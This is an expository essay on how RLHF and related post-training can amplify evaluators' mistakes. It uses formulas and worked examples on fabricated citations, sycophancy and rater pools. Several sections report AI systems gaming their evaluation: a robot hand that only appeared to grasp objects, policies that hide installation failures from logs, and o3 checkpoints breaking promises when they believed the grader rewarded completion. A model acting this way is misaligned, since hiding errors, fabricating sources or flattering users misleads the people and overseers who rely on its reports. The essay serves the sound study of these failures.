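# How strongly current AI training exploits the blind spots of its evaluators

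## How models are trained on evaluators' judgments

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. This pre-training gives the model fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but does not make it a dependable assistant. Developers therefore add post-training, in which people, other models or automatic checks score the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known post-training method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

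The evaluator that scores a model's outputs can be a paid annotator, a user, an AI judge or an automated test. Evaluators make mistakes, and training pushes the model toward whatever scores well, including outputs they scored well by mistake. How much harm this does depends on how training uses the scores.

### The standard pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes three stages of training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts together with good answers and trains the model to imitate them. This teaches the model to follow instructions and gives it a style, but good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is rarely one correct response. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal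 one.

In the next stage, an annotator sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. It was correct, but it was also longer, more polite and more cautious, and the choice alone does not show which of these qualities led the annotator to prefer it.

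From many thousands of such choices the developer fits a reward model, a model that predicts evaluators' judgments as a single number. It is usually a language model itself, with the layer that would predict the next token swapped for one that outputs a score. The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison:

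P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the score of answer A. P is the probability that an annotator shown both will pick A. The function σ turns the difference in score into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives A a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, so the scores can be used to rank answers against each other but not to establish that any of them is good.

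In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward the answers that scored well. The usual objective is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

- π is the policy, the language model in training. π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x.
- E[ r(x, y) ] is the expected reward: the average score over the training prompts and over the answers that the policy itself writes.
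- π_ref is the reference model, the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning, typically straight after supervised fine-tuning.
- KL( π ‖ π_ref ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's own answers, and its unit is the nat.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. It sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify each nat of movement.

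For example, if the reference model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, and the policy answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence on that question is about 0.37 nats.

Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. The smaller β is, the more a difference in reward can change the policy. Under this objective, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. With β at 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and with β at 0.1 it is about 22,000. These ratios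 are the same whether the answer deserved its extra point or got it through an evaluator's mistake. Real training only approximates this optimum. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common algorithm in early RLHF, moves the policy in small, limited steps, so a run may not come near such ratios.

Some developers leave out the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective but trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so annotators' mistakes still affect the policy.

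### Where the scores come from now

The textbook pipeline has one pool of annotators and one reward model. Developers in 2026 draw on more sources, and they mix them.

Paid annotators still supply some of these judgments. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Users also supply judgments, sometimes without thinking of them as training data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model behind ChatGPT that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Anthropic (2026) says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports,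 although this doesn't necessarily mean that the company turns such feedback into a reward.

AI judges now do much of the work that annotators once did. At first, a language model picked the better of two answers using a written list of principles. Newer systems often use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a method in which a rubric breaks the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, a language model assesses each one, and the developer combines the results into one number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes replacing the conventional reward model, for tasks that are hard to verify, with a judge that reasons in words from a rubric. The policy itself acts as the judge. DeepSeek reports that this took only a small set of human annotations.

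The remaining source is automated tests, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends such verifiable rewards wherever a task allows them, because a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can find. Verifiable rewards are mostly unavailable for open-ended helpfulness. Even where a check exists, it tends to cover a narrow part of quality, since code that passes its tests can still be hard to read and a correct answer can come with a dishonest explanation.

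*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open model, describes a simple version of the mixture, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in many task environments at once and then RLHF. For the model's larger successor, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own training recipe. Hidden tests scored the software engineering specialist, a fixed program checked whether the safety specialist had resisted planted instructions, and a language-model judge scored the chat specialist. A single student model then learned to match the specialists' word-by-word probabilities on text the student had written. DeepSeek merged its specialists in a similar way. Other developers build the mixture into the reward itself. For example, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) computes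 one score from rubrics, an overall judgment and code-based checks. OpenAI also describes rewards from a variety of sources, whose relative weights shape the model's final behavior.

Human error therefore affects some of a model's behavior more than the rest. It may hardly affect how the model does arithmetic but still shape how it gives advice. Human judgments also influence training when an AI does the judging. In the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA model, a language model compared every pair of answers to a prompt, but NVIDIA had trained that judge within a framework built on human preference data. The judge may have learned to overlook the same things people overlooked when they made their choices.

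### Three rewards and two gaps

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that are often all called "reward". The training reward is the score the algorithm uses. The human reward is the judgment real people would give, typically one person at a time and under time pressure. The true reward is the quality the developer wants, such as whether an answer is correct. Determining the true reward usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale.

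The error in any one score then splits into two parts:

training reward − true reward = (training reward − human reward) + (human reward − true reward)

The first bracket is the scoring system's error in predicting people's judgments, and the second is people's error in judging quality. A policy can gain from either error, but the consequences differ.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, mentions models that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gave such text a high score. Any reader would see that the text was worthless, so the developer can look at some samples, reject them and repair the reward model. The book also mentions models that learned to write long, confident-sounding answers that scored well without being more helpful. Readers may well approve of those answers, and when they share the reward model's mistake, the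 developer can't rely on samples to reveal the problem.

Wen and colleagues argue that fooling people is more harmful than exploiting a reward model, and harder for training to bring about. The algorithm receives the reward model's scores but never people's ratings, so a trick that raises the scores fools people only if it happens to work on them too. It may do so quite often, because the reward model was trained on people's judgments. If annotators fall for rhetoric, a reward model fitted to their choices will probably score rhetoric highly, and a policy that becomes more rhetorical to raise its score will persuade the annotators as well.

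NVIDIA writes in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* that larger and more capable policies increasingly tend to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model is smaller or weaker than the policy. This observation is about exploiting the reward model, and it doesn't show how often the same policies also get better at winning undeserved approval from people. A related term, overoptimization, means training past the point where a rising training reward still brings a rising true reward.

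### Blind spots and random errors

A blind spot is a kind of output that an evaluator predictably scores higher than it deserves. An annotator may also misread a question, lose concentration or click the wrong button, but these mistakes affect good and bad answers alike, so they don't give training anything to exploit.

Suppose answer A is two points better than answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a careful annotator picks A 88 percent of the time, and a careless one, whose choices depend only half as strongly on quality, picks A 73 percent of the time. Carelessness weakens the signal, but the reward model can still recover the right order from enough comparisons. Now suppose that B contains an invented reference that the careful annotator cannot check, and that the reference raises the annotator's rating of B by three points. B is now rated one point above A, and the annotator picks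 A only 27 percent of the time. More comparisons of this kind reinforce the wrong order in the reward model. Because the error is tied to a recognizable feature, the policy can learn to produce that feature.

The classic illustration is in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a report on joint work with DeepMind's safety team. It describes an early version of the same loop for simulated robots and video games. A person watched two short clips of the system's behavior and chose the one closer to the goal. The system inferred a reward function from these choices and used reinforcement learning to improve its behavior against that function. About 900 choices taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

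The flat image gave the evaluators in that case too little sense of depth, and anyone who watched the same clips would have been prone to the same error. The robot needn't have intended to deceive anyone, because reinforcement learning makes hovering in front of the object more frequent if evaluators prefer clips that show it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This shows that training on human approval can exploit a blind spot that nobody planted. However, OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happened, and a robot hand in front of a single camera had far fewer ways to win approval than a language model has.

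### The question

Researchers still disagree about how strongly training pushes current language models to exploit their evaluators' blind spots. Some think this happens routinely, and that models trained for higher reward get better at convincing people they are right even when they are wrong. Wen and colleagues set out to test whether this happens. Others think the pressure in today's pipelines is weak and noisy, and that it mostly affects harmless features such as length, format and tone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* gives this second view some support by claiming that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards.

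## What it means for training to target a weakness

Suppose training makes one model's answers longer on every topic and leads another model to invent references only on topics where its annotators cannot look them up. Both models gain reward from evaluators' mistakes. A developer can see the extra length in almost any sample of answers. The invented references are absent from answers to the questions that are easiest to test, so ordinary checks make the second model look better than it is. People who disagree about how strongly training exploits blind spots partly disagree about which of these two models current pipelines tend to produce.

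### Diffuse and targeted pressure

They differ in the reward gap. For a feature of answers, such as a bulleted list or an invented reference, the reward gap is the average reward of the reference model's answers that have the feature, minus the average reward of those that lack it. The gap can differ between cases where evaluators can check for the feature and cases where they can't.

Pressure toward a feature is diffuse when the gap is positive and about the same where evaluators can check as where they can't. Pressure toward a bad behavior is targeted when the gap is positive where evaluators can't check and smaller or negative where they can. A real case can include both. If invented references earn 0.2 points where annotators can look them up and 0.5 points where they can't, then 0.2 points of the pressure are diffuse and 0.3 are targeted.

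Training can target a weakness by situation or by evaluator. When it targets by situation, the bad behavior increases on tasks, or in parts of an answer, that evaluators can't check, whoever the evaluator is. When it targets by evaluator, the bad behavior increases with people who are easy to fool but not with people who would notice, even when both ask the same question.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models targeting by situation. In the model, the evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest and judges accordingly. In one example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. If the assistant runs an installation normally, a failure leaves an error message. The assistant can also run it with a setting that discards error messages, or skip it. A log with no trace of the installation could therefore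 mean that the assistant never tried, or that it failed and hid the failure. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, that log looks better than one with an error, and the highest-scoring policy hides errors.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy scores better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. They also describe overjustification, in which the policy performs worse in fact to make a better impression, for example by filling the log with detail that the evaluator would rather not read. They prove that, if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. The theorem applies to the policy that training would reach at the optimum. Their experiments, which used a simulated evaluator and a handful of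 possible actions, confirm that the incentive exists but don't estimate its size for a language model.

Targeting the weaknesses of individual evaluators requires two more things of the training setup. The reward has to differ between people, and the prompt has to contain some sign of who is judging, such as a remark that reveals how much the person knows. A reward model fitted to a pool of anonymous annotators gives each answer a single score, so it captures little of how the annotators differ. Ratings from users who judge the answers to their own questions can meet both requirements.

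### From a reward gap to a change in behavior

As a formula, the best possible policy under the KL-penalized objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's answers to prompt x. No other policy does better than π*, because the objective for any policy π equals β ln Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). Only the second term depends on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

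Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this result to calculate how often a feature appears after training. (They write β for the inverse quantity, so a larger β in their formulas means stronger optimization.) Let g be 1 for answers that have the feature and 0 for answers that don't. The feature's frequency under the best policy is the reference model's average of g · e^(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the original frequency leaves

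change in frequency = Cov( g, e^(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance, taken over the reference model's answers, is positive when answers with the feature tend to carry larger weights than the others. If β is large compared with the differences in reward, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

change in frequency ≈ Cov( g, r ) / β = p(1 − p) · gap / β

where p is the feature's frequency in the reference model. To a first approximation, then, training adds whatever goes along with high reward, in proportion to how strongly it does so.

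The covariance between the feature and the reward doesn't depend on why they go together. Answers with invented references may score well because references impress annotators, or because the same answers happen to be more thorough in other ways. In either case, training makes the references more frequent. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), an economist's analysis, also treats RLHF as an exponential reweighting, and concludes that it raises quality when the reward tracks true quality but can amplify the error when it doesn't.

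### A worked example

Suppose that 5% of the reference model's answers to some set of questions contain a fabricated citation, that the reward gap is 0.5 and that β is 0.1. Suppose also that rewards vary in the same way among answers with and without a fabrication, apart from the half-point shift. The weight on fabricating answers is then e^(0.5/0.1) = e^5, or about 148, relative to the rest, and their frequency after training is

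0.05 · e^5 / (0.95 + 0.05 · e^5) ≈ 0.89

A habit that appeared in 5% of answers now appears in almost 90%. The linear approximation predicts only 29%, because it fails when the gap is several times larger than β. The starting frequency also matters. A fabrication that began in 0.1% of answers would reach 13%, and one that the reference model never produced would stay at zero.

The gap of 0.5 is a net figure. Suppose that a fabricated citation gains one point when the evaluator misses it and loses four when the evaluator catches it, and that the reward model learns the average. If evaluators catch one fabrication in ten, the gap is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, as above. If they catch two in ten, the gap is zero and training does not change how often the model fabricates citations. If they catch three in ten, the gap is −0.5 and the frequency falls from 5% to about 0.04%. Training can therefore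 nearly eliminate fabrications even when evaluators miss most of them, provided that the penalty for those they catch is large enough.

The gap also depends on how evaluators rate the honest answers. If the reference model often gives a real citation or explains clearly what it doesn't know, and evaluators prefer these answers to the fabrications, the gap is negative and training suppresses the trick. So the existence of a blind spot doesn't show that training exploits it.

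The difference between diffuse and targeted pressure appears when evaluators can check citations for some questions but not for others. In the table, both kinds of question start at 5% fabrication, and β stays at 0.1.

| Reward gap where evaluators can check | Reward gap where they can't | Fabrication after training where they can check | Fabrication after training where they can't | Pressure toward fabrication |
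|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 89% | 89% | Diffuse |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.04% | 89% | Targeted |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.04% | 5% | None |

In the last row, training reduces fabrication where evaluators look and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The finished model fabricates far more in the evaluators' blind spots, but training did not increase fabrication there. An audit of the finished model alone could easily mistake this gap for targeting, so the comparison has to include the reference model.

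The middle row also assumes that the reward model scores the two kinds of question differently. If it can't distinguish them and they are equally common, it may learn an average gap of zero, and fabrication then stays at 5% on both. Targeting by situation therefore requires a reward that varies with the situation and a policy that can distinguish between situations.

### Agreement with the user

Shapira and colleagues developed the mathematics to explain sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. When optimization is weak, their result reduces to the mean-gap condition, which compares two averages. On a given prompt, training increases agreement if the reference model's agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than its correcting answers, and reduces agreement if they receive a lower one.

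Under stronger optimization the averages can mislead, because exponential weights favor extreme scores. In an example similar to one of their constructions, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, and training with β at 1 makes it more common. With β at 0.1, the few high-scoring corrections get so much weight that agreement nearly vanishes.

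The paper also traces the gap back to annotators, whose choices affect it only when they compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. If P is the probability that annotators choose the agreeing answer in such a pair, the log-odds of that choice are ln(P / (1 − P)). If annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the average of these log-odds equals the mean reward gap. This average can be negative even when annotators favor agreement most of the time. For example, if 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons and the other 10% win only 1%, agreement wins 54% overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimization would reduce agreement.

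Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favor agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, but they did not test this.

They tested how often real reward models have such a gap. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They then scored all the answers with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On about 30 to 40% of prompts, the supportive answers scored higher on average than the answers meant to be accurate. This share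 was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first reply.

Next they tested whether the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimization. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favored agreement and fell on the rest. They had measured the gap on a different model's answers, which makes its success as a predictor more convincing. A separate model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

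The experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is. The instruction to support the user probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to an encouraging style. They did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models were also small by commercial standards. The 30 to 40% figure also means that the reward favored the correction on most prompts.

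The experiment also doesn't separate diffuse from targeted pressure. A gap like this one would appear whether annotators liked agreement in general or rewarded it only when they didn't know the answer. Telling these apart would require comparing questions that annotators could check with questions that they couldn't.

Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the reference model's level. If m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over correcting ones, it is

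λ = max( 0, β · ln( m₁ / m₀ ) )

In the citation example, the corresponding penalty would be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which exactly cancels the gap. Of all the policies that meet the condition, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it preserves as much as possible of what training otherwise taught. The paper derives the penalty but does not train a model with it, although it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

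The penalty needs a detector that recognizes agreement, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also has to apply only to prompts whose premise is false. Those prompts are easy to identify on a benchmark with known answers, but much harder to identify where annotators went wrong because they couldn't tell that the premise was false.

### Selection and reasoning about the grader

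The software assistant in Lang and colleagues' example does not need to know that anyone is grading it, and neither did the robot hand that hovered in front of an object. Training can target a grader's weakness without the model reasoning about the grader, and the reverse can also happen.

In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published an account of training called the behavioral selection model. On this account, AIs with different motivations can all produce highly rewarded behavior, so the reward alone is not enough to tell which motivation training has instilled. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. For example, a model that has only learned a habit of hiding errors might hide them in situations like those in training, while a model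 that works out what its grader can see might also find ways of hiding them that never came up in training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for the second kind of model. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behavior. To measure this, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

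The models were checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The checkpoints mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in about 30% of transcripts from these evaluations but took actions aimed at the grader in about 40%, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have missed some cases.

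*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment site, reports a related trend in o3 and newer OpenAI models, whose reasoning about how a task is scored or overseen increased over part of their capabilities training.

These results make it harder to assume that current models respond to reward only through blind selection, but they don't show that the models had learned to exploit evaluators' blind spots. Højmark and colleagues themselves planted the beliefs, and they measured whose preferences a model follows, whether or not the grader can check the result. The late checkpoint broke its promise because the documents suggested that the grader wanted completion, not because the grader would fail to notice.

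### Three hard cases

A preference for longer answers could create either diffuse or targeted pressure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this preference by rewriting answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature. The reward models and AI judges in the study chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, a fairly mild preference compared with 89.5% for answers in list form. Any reader can see how long an answer is, but one who doesn't know the subject may mistake padding for thoroughness. The pressure would be diffuse if training lengthened answers by the same amount on every subject, and targeted if it added padding mainly on subjects that annotators don't know.

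Confident tone is a harder case, because evaluators can see it but it can affect how well they check everything else. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models answer assertively or cautiously, asked crowd workers to mark factual errors, and compared their marks with the researchers' own careful annotation of a subset. The crowd workers missed errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues point out that annotators look for shortcuts, and judging style takes less effort than checking facts.

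An assertive answer may enlarge the evaluator's blind spot. If so, even evaluators who don't reward confidence itself would penalize a false claim less when the model states it firmly, and training would favor stating false claims firmly. Training targets this weakness when confidence rises most on wrong claims that the evaluator can't check, whereas a general rise in confidence is diffuse pressure.

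It is less clear how much evaluators reward confidence in the first place. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86, so it penalized doubt heavily but did not favor emphasis over plain statement. In the human comparison data, emphatic wording was slightly more common in the answers that annotators rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). These counts cover particular expressions of certainty, whereas Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of whole answers, which may explain why assertiveness looks more persuasive in their study.

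A rater may miss a false claim because they have no time to read the passage it appears in. They could have caught it with another ten minutes, so the blind spot comes from working conditions rather than a lack of knowledge, but it still affects training because the reward reflects only what the rater noticed. If the rater ignores the passage entirely, a false claim there earns no more reward than a true one, and training does not make false claims more frequent. If the passage makes the answer look more complete at a glance, and the model can fill it more easily with false claims than with true ones, then false claims tend to earn higher reward and training will add more of them. Training would then target the situation in which raters miss errors, increasing false claims in passages they skim but not in passages they read.

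In all of these cases, the test is whether training increases the bad behavior more where the evaluator is blind than where the evaluator can check. Researchers have to measure the increase from the reference model, and they should compare odds, because percentage points can mislead when the starting frequencies differ. In the citation example, the same gap of 0.5 raised one model's fabrication rate from 5% to 89% and another's from 0.1% to 13%, but it multiplied the odds of a fabrication by 148 in both. Researchers also need to establish independently what evaluators can check, for instance by giving some of them the correct answer or more time. If they counted as blind every case in which evaluators approved a bad answer, they would mistake random slips for blind spots.

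## Which rater errors survive in a pool of raters

A model in training usually gets no information about which annotator will judge its answer. The prompt doesn't name the annotator, and similar questions may go to different people. If the model learns a trick that fools only some annotators, it therefore can't use the trick only on them. Its reward reflects the average judgment of everyone who might have scored the answer, which limits how far training can exploit one person's weakness.

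### What averaging removes

In the fabricated-citation example, a reward gap of 0.5 raised the share of answers with a fabrication from 5% to 89%, with β at 0.1. Suppose only one annotator in ten is fooled, with a personal gap of 0.5, and the other nine are indifferent. The average gap is then 0.05, the weight on fabricating answers is e^(0.05/0.1), or about 1.65, and their frequency rises from 5% to about 8%. If the other nine dislike fabrications even slightly, by 0.1 points each, the average gap becomes −0.04 and the frequency falls to 3.4%.

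| Annotators who fall for the trick (the rest are indifferent) | Average reward gap | Fabrication after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 3 in 10 | 0.15 | 19% |
| 6 in 10 | 0.30 | 51% |
| 10 in 10 | 0.50 | 89% |

Hiring more annotators makes the average rating steadier, because random errors cancel, but it doesn't change the gap if the same fraction of them fall for the trick. A pool of 10,000 in which 1,000 fall for it produces the same gap as a pool of ten in which one does.

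Paired comparison also limits how much one annotator can contribute. If one annotator in ten always picks the fabrication and the rest choose at random, the fabrication wins 55% of its comparisons. This corresponds to a gap of 0.2, and to fabrication in 28% of answers after training, however strongly that one annotator prefers invented references.

Developers often have one person judge each pair of answers, and average opinions only later, when they fit a single reward model to all the comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) imitates typical RLHF data by randomly keeping one of the four judgments on each of the 10,461 comparisons in the MultiPref dataset.

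Individual judgments can be very unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each person gave on pairs of similar prompts, and counted scores at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and on about a third in another, PluriHarms. Some of the differences may be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical. But instability alone gives a policy little to exploit. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that if annotators' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, a reward model with enough comparisons ranks the answers by their average value. A blind spot breaks this condition because the deviations then depend on the answer's content.

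### Errors with a common cause

If annotators have five minutes for each comparison and tracing a reference takes ten, hardly anyone will trace it, and adding more annotators with the same limit won't fix this. The same applies when nobody in the pool can open the source, or when the instructions don't mention references. Many annotators may also skim the same kind of passage when they are tired late in a long shift. A preference for agreement or a confident tone can also be common enough to bias the average rating.

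Before RLHF became widespread, researchers had evidence that people's labeling errors depend on the material being labeled. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) used tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech and crowd workers had later relabeled the words. The crowd's majority vote differed from the experts' label in 20.46% of cases. Chong and colleagues corrupted the expert labels in several ways, trained a language model on each version, and tested it against both the corrupted labels and the originals. Replacing labels at random did little harm, even at high rates. Real human errors steadily lowered the model's accuracy on the experts' labels as the errors became more common, because they correlated with features of the text and the model could learn them.

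The model's measured accuracy could hide the errors it had learned. When 5% of the labels came from dissenting annotators, the model scored 89.3% on the corrupted test and 92.8% by the experts' standard. When the errors were those of the crowd's majority, it again scored 89.3% on the corrupted test, but only 82.0% by the experts' standard. The majority version contained about four times as many errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of annotators sharing the same errors. Still, a developer with only the crowd's labels would have seen the same score both times. Marking parts of speech is very different from comparing a chatbot's answers, and the experiment involved no reinforcement learning. It supports an earlier step in the argument, that majorities make systematic mistakes and that a model can learn them.

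Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the annotators' own condition could be a shared cause of error. They hypothesize that people who work under stress for long periods come to prefer answers that validate feelings immediately and postpone practical advice. In one illustration, annotators make 20% of their judgments under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing such an answer by 15 percentage points. This raises the chance across the whole dataset from 50% to 53%, which a reward model would represent as a reward gap of about 0.12. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the favored answer by 3.3, enough to raise a habit from 5% of answers to 15%.

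They also calculate that when 1,000 annotators share working conditions in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group, the pool provides about as much information as 48 independent people. The correlation makes the average less certain but leaves its expected shift at three points, the same as if all 1,000 worked independently.

None of these figures comes from measurements of RLHF annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite documented psychological strain in content moderation and safety labeling, which sometimes use the same vendors and similar contracts. It is not known whether people who compare chatbot answers suffer comparable strain, or whether it changes their choices. The pilot study they plan would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable on public models, but it could not trace that style to annotators. Testing their most direct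 prediction, that annotators' preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing content, would require records that only developers and vendors hold. They do establish that if such a shift exists, neither a larger pool nor a test set from the same workforce would reveal it.

### Who is in the pool, and how often they agree

Developers assemble their rater pools very differently. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares how pipelines select and instruct annotators, validate their work and combine their judgments, and notes that technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all. This makes it hard to tell how varied the pool used for a given commercial model was.

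*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. Three to five people judged each comparison. NVIDIA kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart.

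After this filtering, agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Part of that agreement comes from the filtering. In an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 on the initial ratings to 0.706 after NVIDIA kept the three closest of up to five ratings and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others or whom it considered untrustworthy. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on almost 80% of 300 sampled comparisons, compared with 60 to 75% elsewhere.

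Filtering by agreement removes careless work, but it also strengthens whatever view most annotators hold. Suppose, as before, a fabricated citation gains one point from an annotator who misses it and loses four from one who catches it, and each of five annotators has an independent 30% chance of catching it. Averaging all five ratings gives an expected gap of −0.5, and training nearly eliminates fabrication. If the developer keeps only the three closest ratings, the penalty counts only when at least three of the five annotators catch the fabrication, which happens 16.3% of the time. The gap becomes 0.837 × 1 − 0.163 × 4, or about 0.185, and training raises fabrication from 5% to 25%. Agreement is a good guide to quality only where most annotators can see the error. If each annotator had a 70% chance of catching the fabrication, the same filter would help, because a majority would catch it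 84% of the time.

Annotators' use of AI tools could make their errors more alike without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to check claims online but prohibited them from using language models. A developer can't easily find out how many annotators comply with such a rule. In *TaP*, language models that judged the comparisons agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. Some of that agreement may reflect good judgment. But if thousands of annotators asked the same assistant about subjects they didn't know, their answers would amount to little more than one opinion on the questions where independent checks matter most.

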